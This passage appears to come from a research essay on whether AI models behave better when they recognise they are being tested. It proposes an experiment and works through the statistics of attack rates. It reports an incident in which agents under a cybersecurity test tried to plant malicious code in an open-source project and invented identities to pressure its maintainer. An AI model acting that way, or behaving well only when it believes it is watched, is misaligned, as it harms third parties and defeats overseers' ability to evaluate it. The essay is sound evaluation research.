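This limit is 0.8% if the trained model recognizes half the tests and 4% if it recognizes 90%. Recognition could explain the whole improvement only if the model recognized about 97% of the tests, where the limit reaches the original 13%. That is a high rate, but a reviewer can't rule it out by reading the model's reasoning, because a model may recognize a test without writing that it has.

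The calculation covers tests the model doesn't recognize as tests, which may still differ from real use in other ways. Researchers also can't apply it by dropping the runs in which the model mentions a test. The model may do so more often in the most artificial scenarios, which would make the remaining runs a biased sample. Researchers need to change whether the model believes it is being tested while keeping the task the same.

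Such an experiment would be a useful follow-up to a July 2026 incident at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that, during a cybersecurity test, agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The models were Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, quotes the institute's count of 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two challenges.

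Suppose researchers replay the scenario with newer models, which attack less often but also say more often that they are being tested. The lower attack rate could mean that the newer models have better judgement, or that they behave better when they suspect a test.

To find out whether the models hold back because they suspect a test or because their judgement has improved, the researchers could tell them that the target is a real, unrelated person. If the models suspect a test, believing this should make them attack more often. If their judgement has improved, it should make no difference or reduce the attacks further. An unchanged attack rate would be evidence of better judgement only if the models believed what they were told.

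Such an experiment would need many runs. Suppose an older model attacked in 19 of 122 attempts and a newer one in five of 122. The exact ordinary p-value would be 0.004, but if the result had been published only because it was significant at 0.05, the selective p-value would be 0.26. A fall of almost three-quarters would then be weak evidence of any change, let alone of its cause. More attempts at the same two challenges would also not show how the models behave in other situations.
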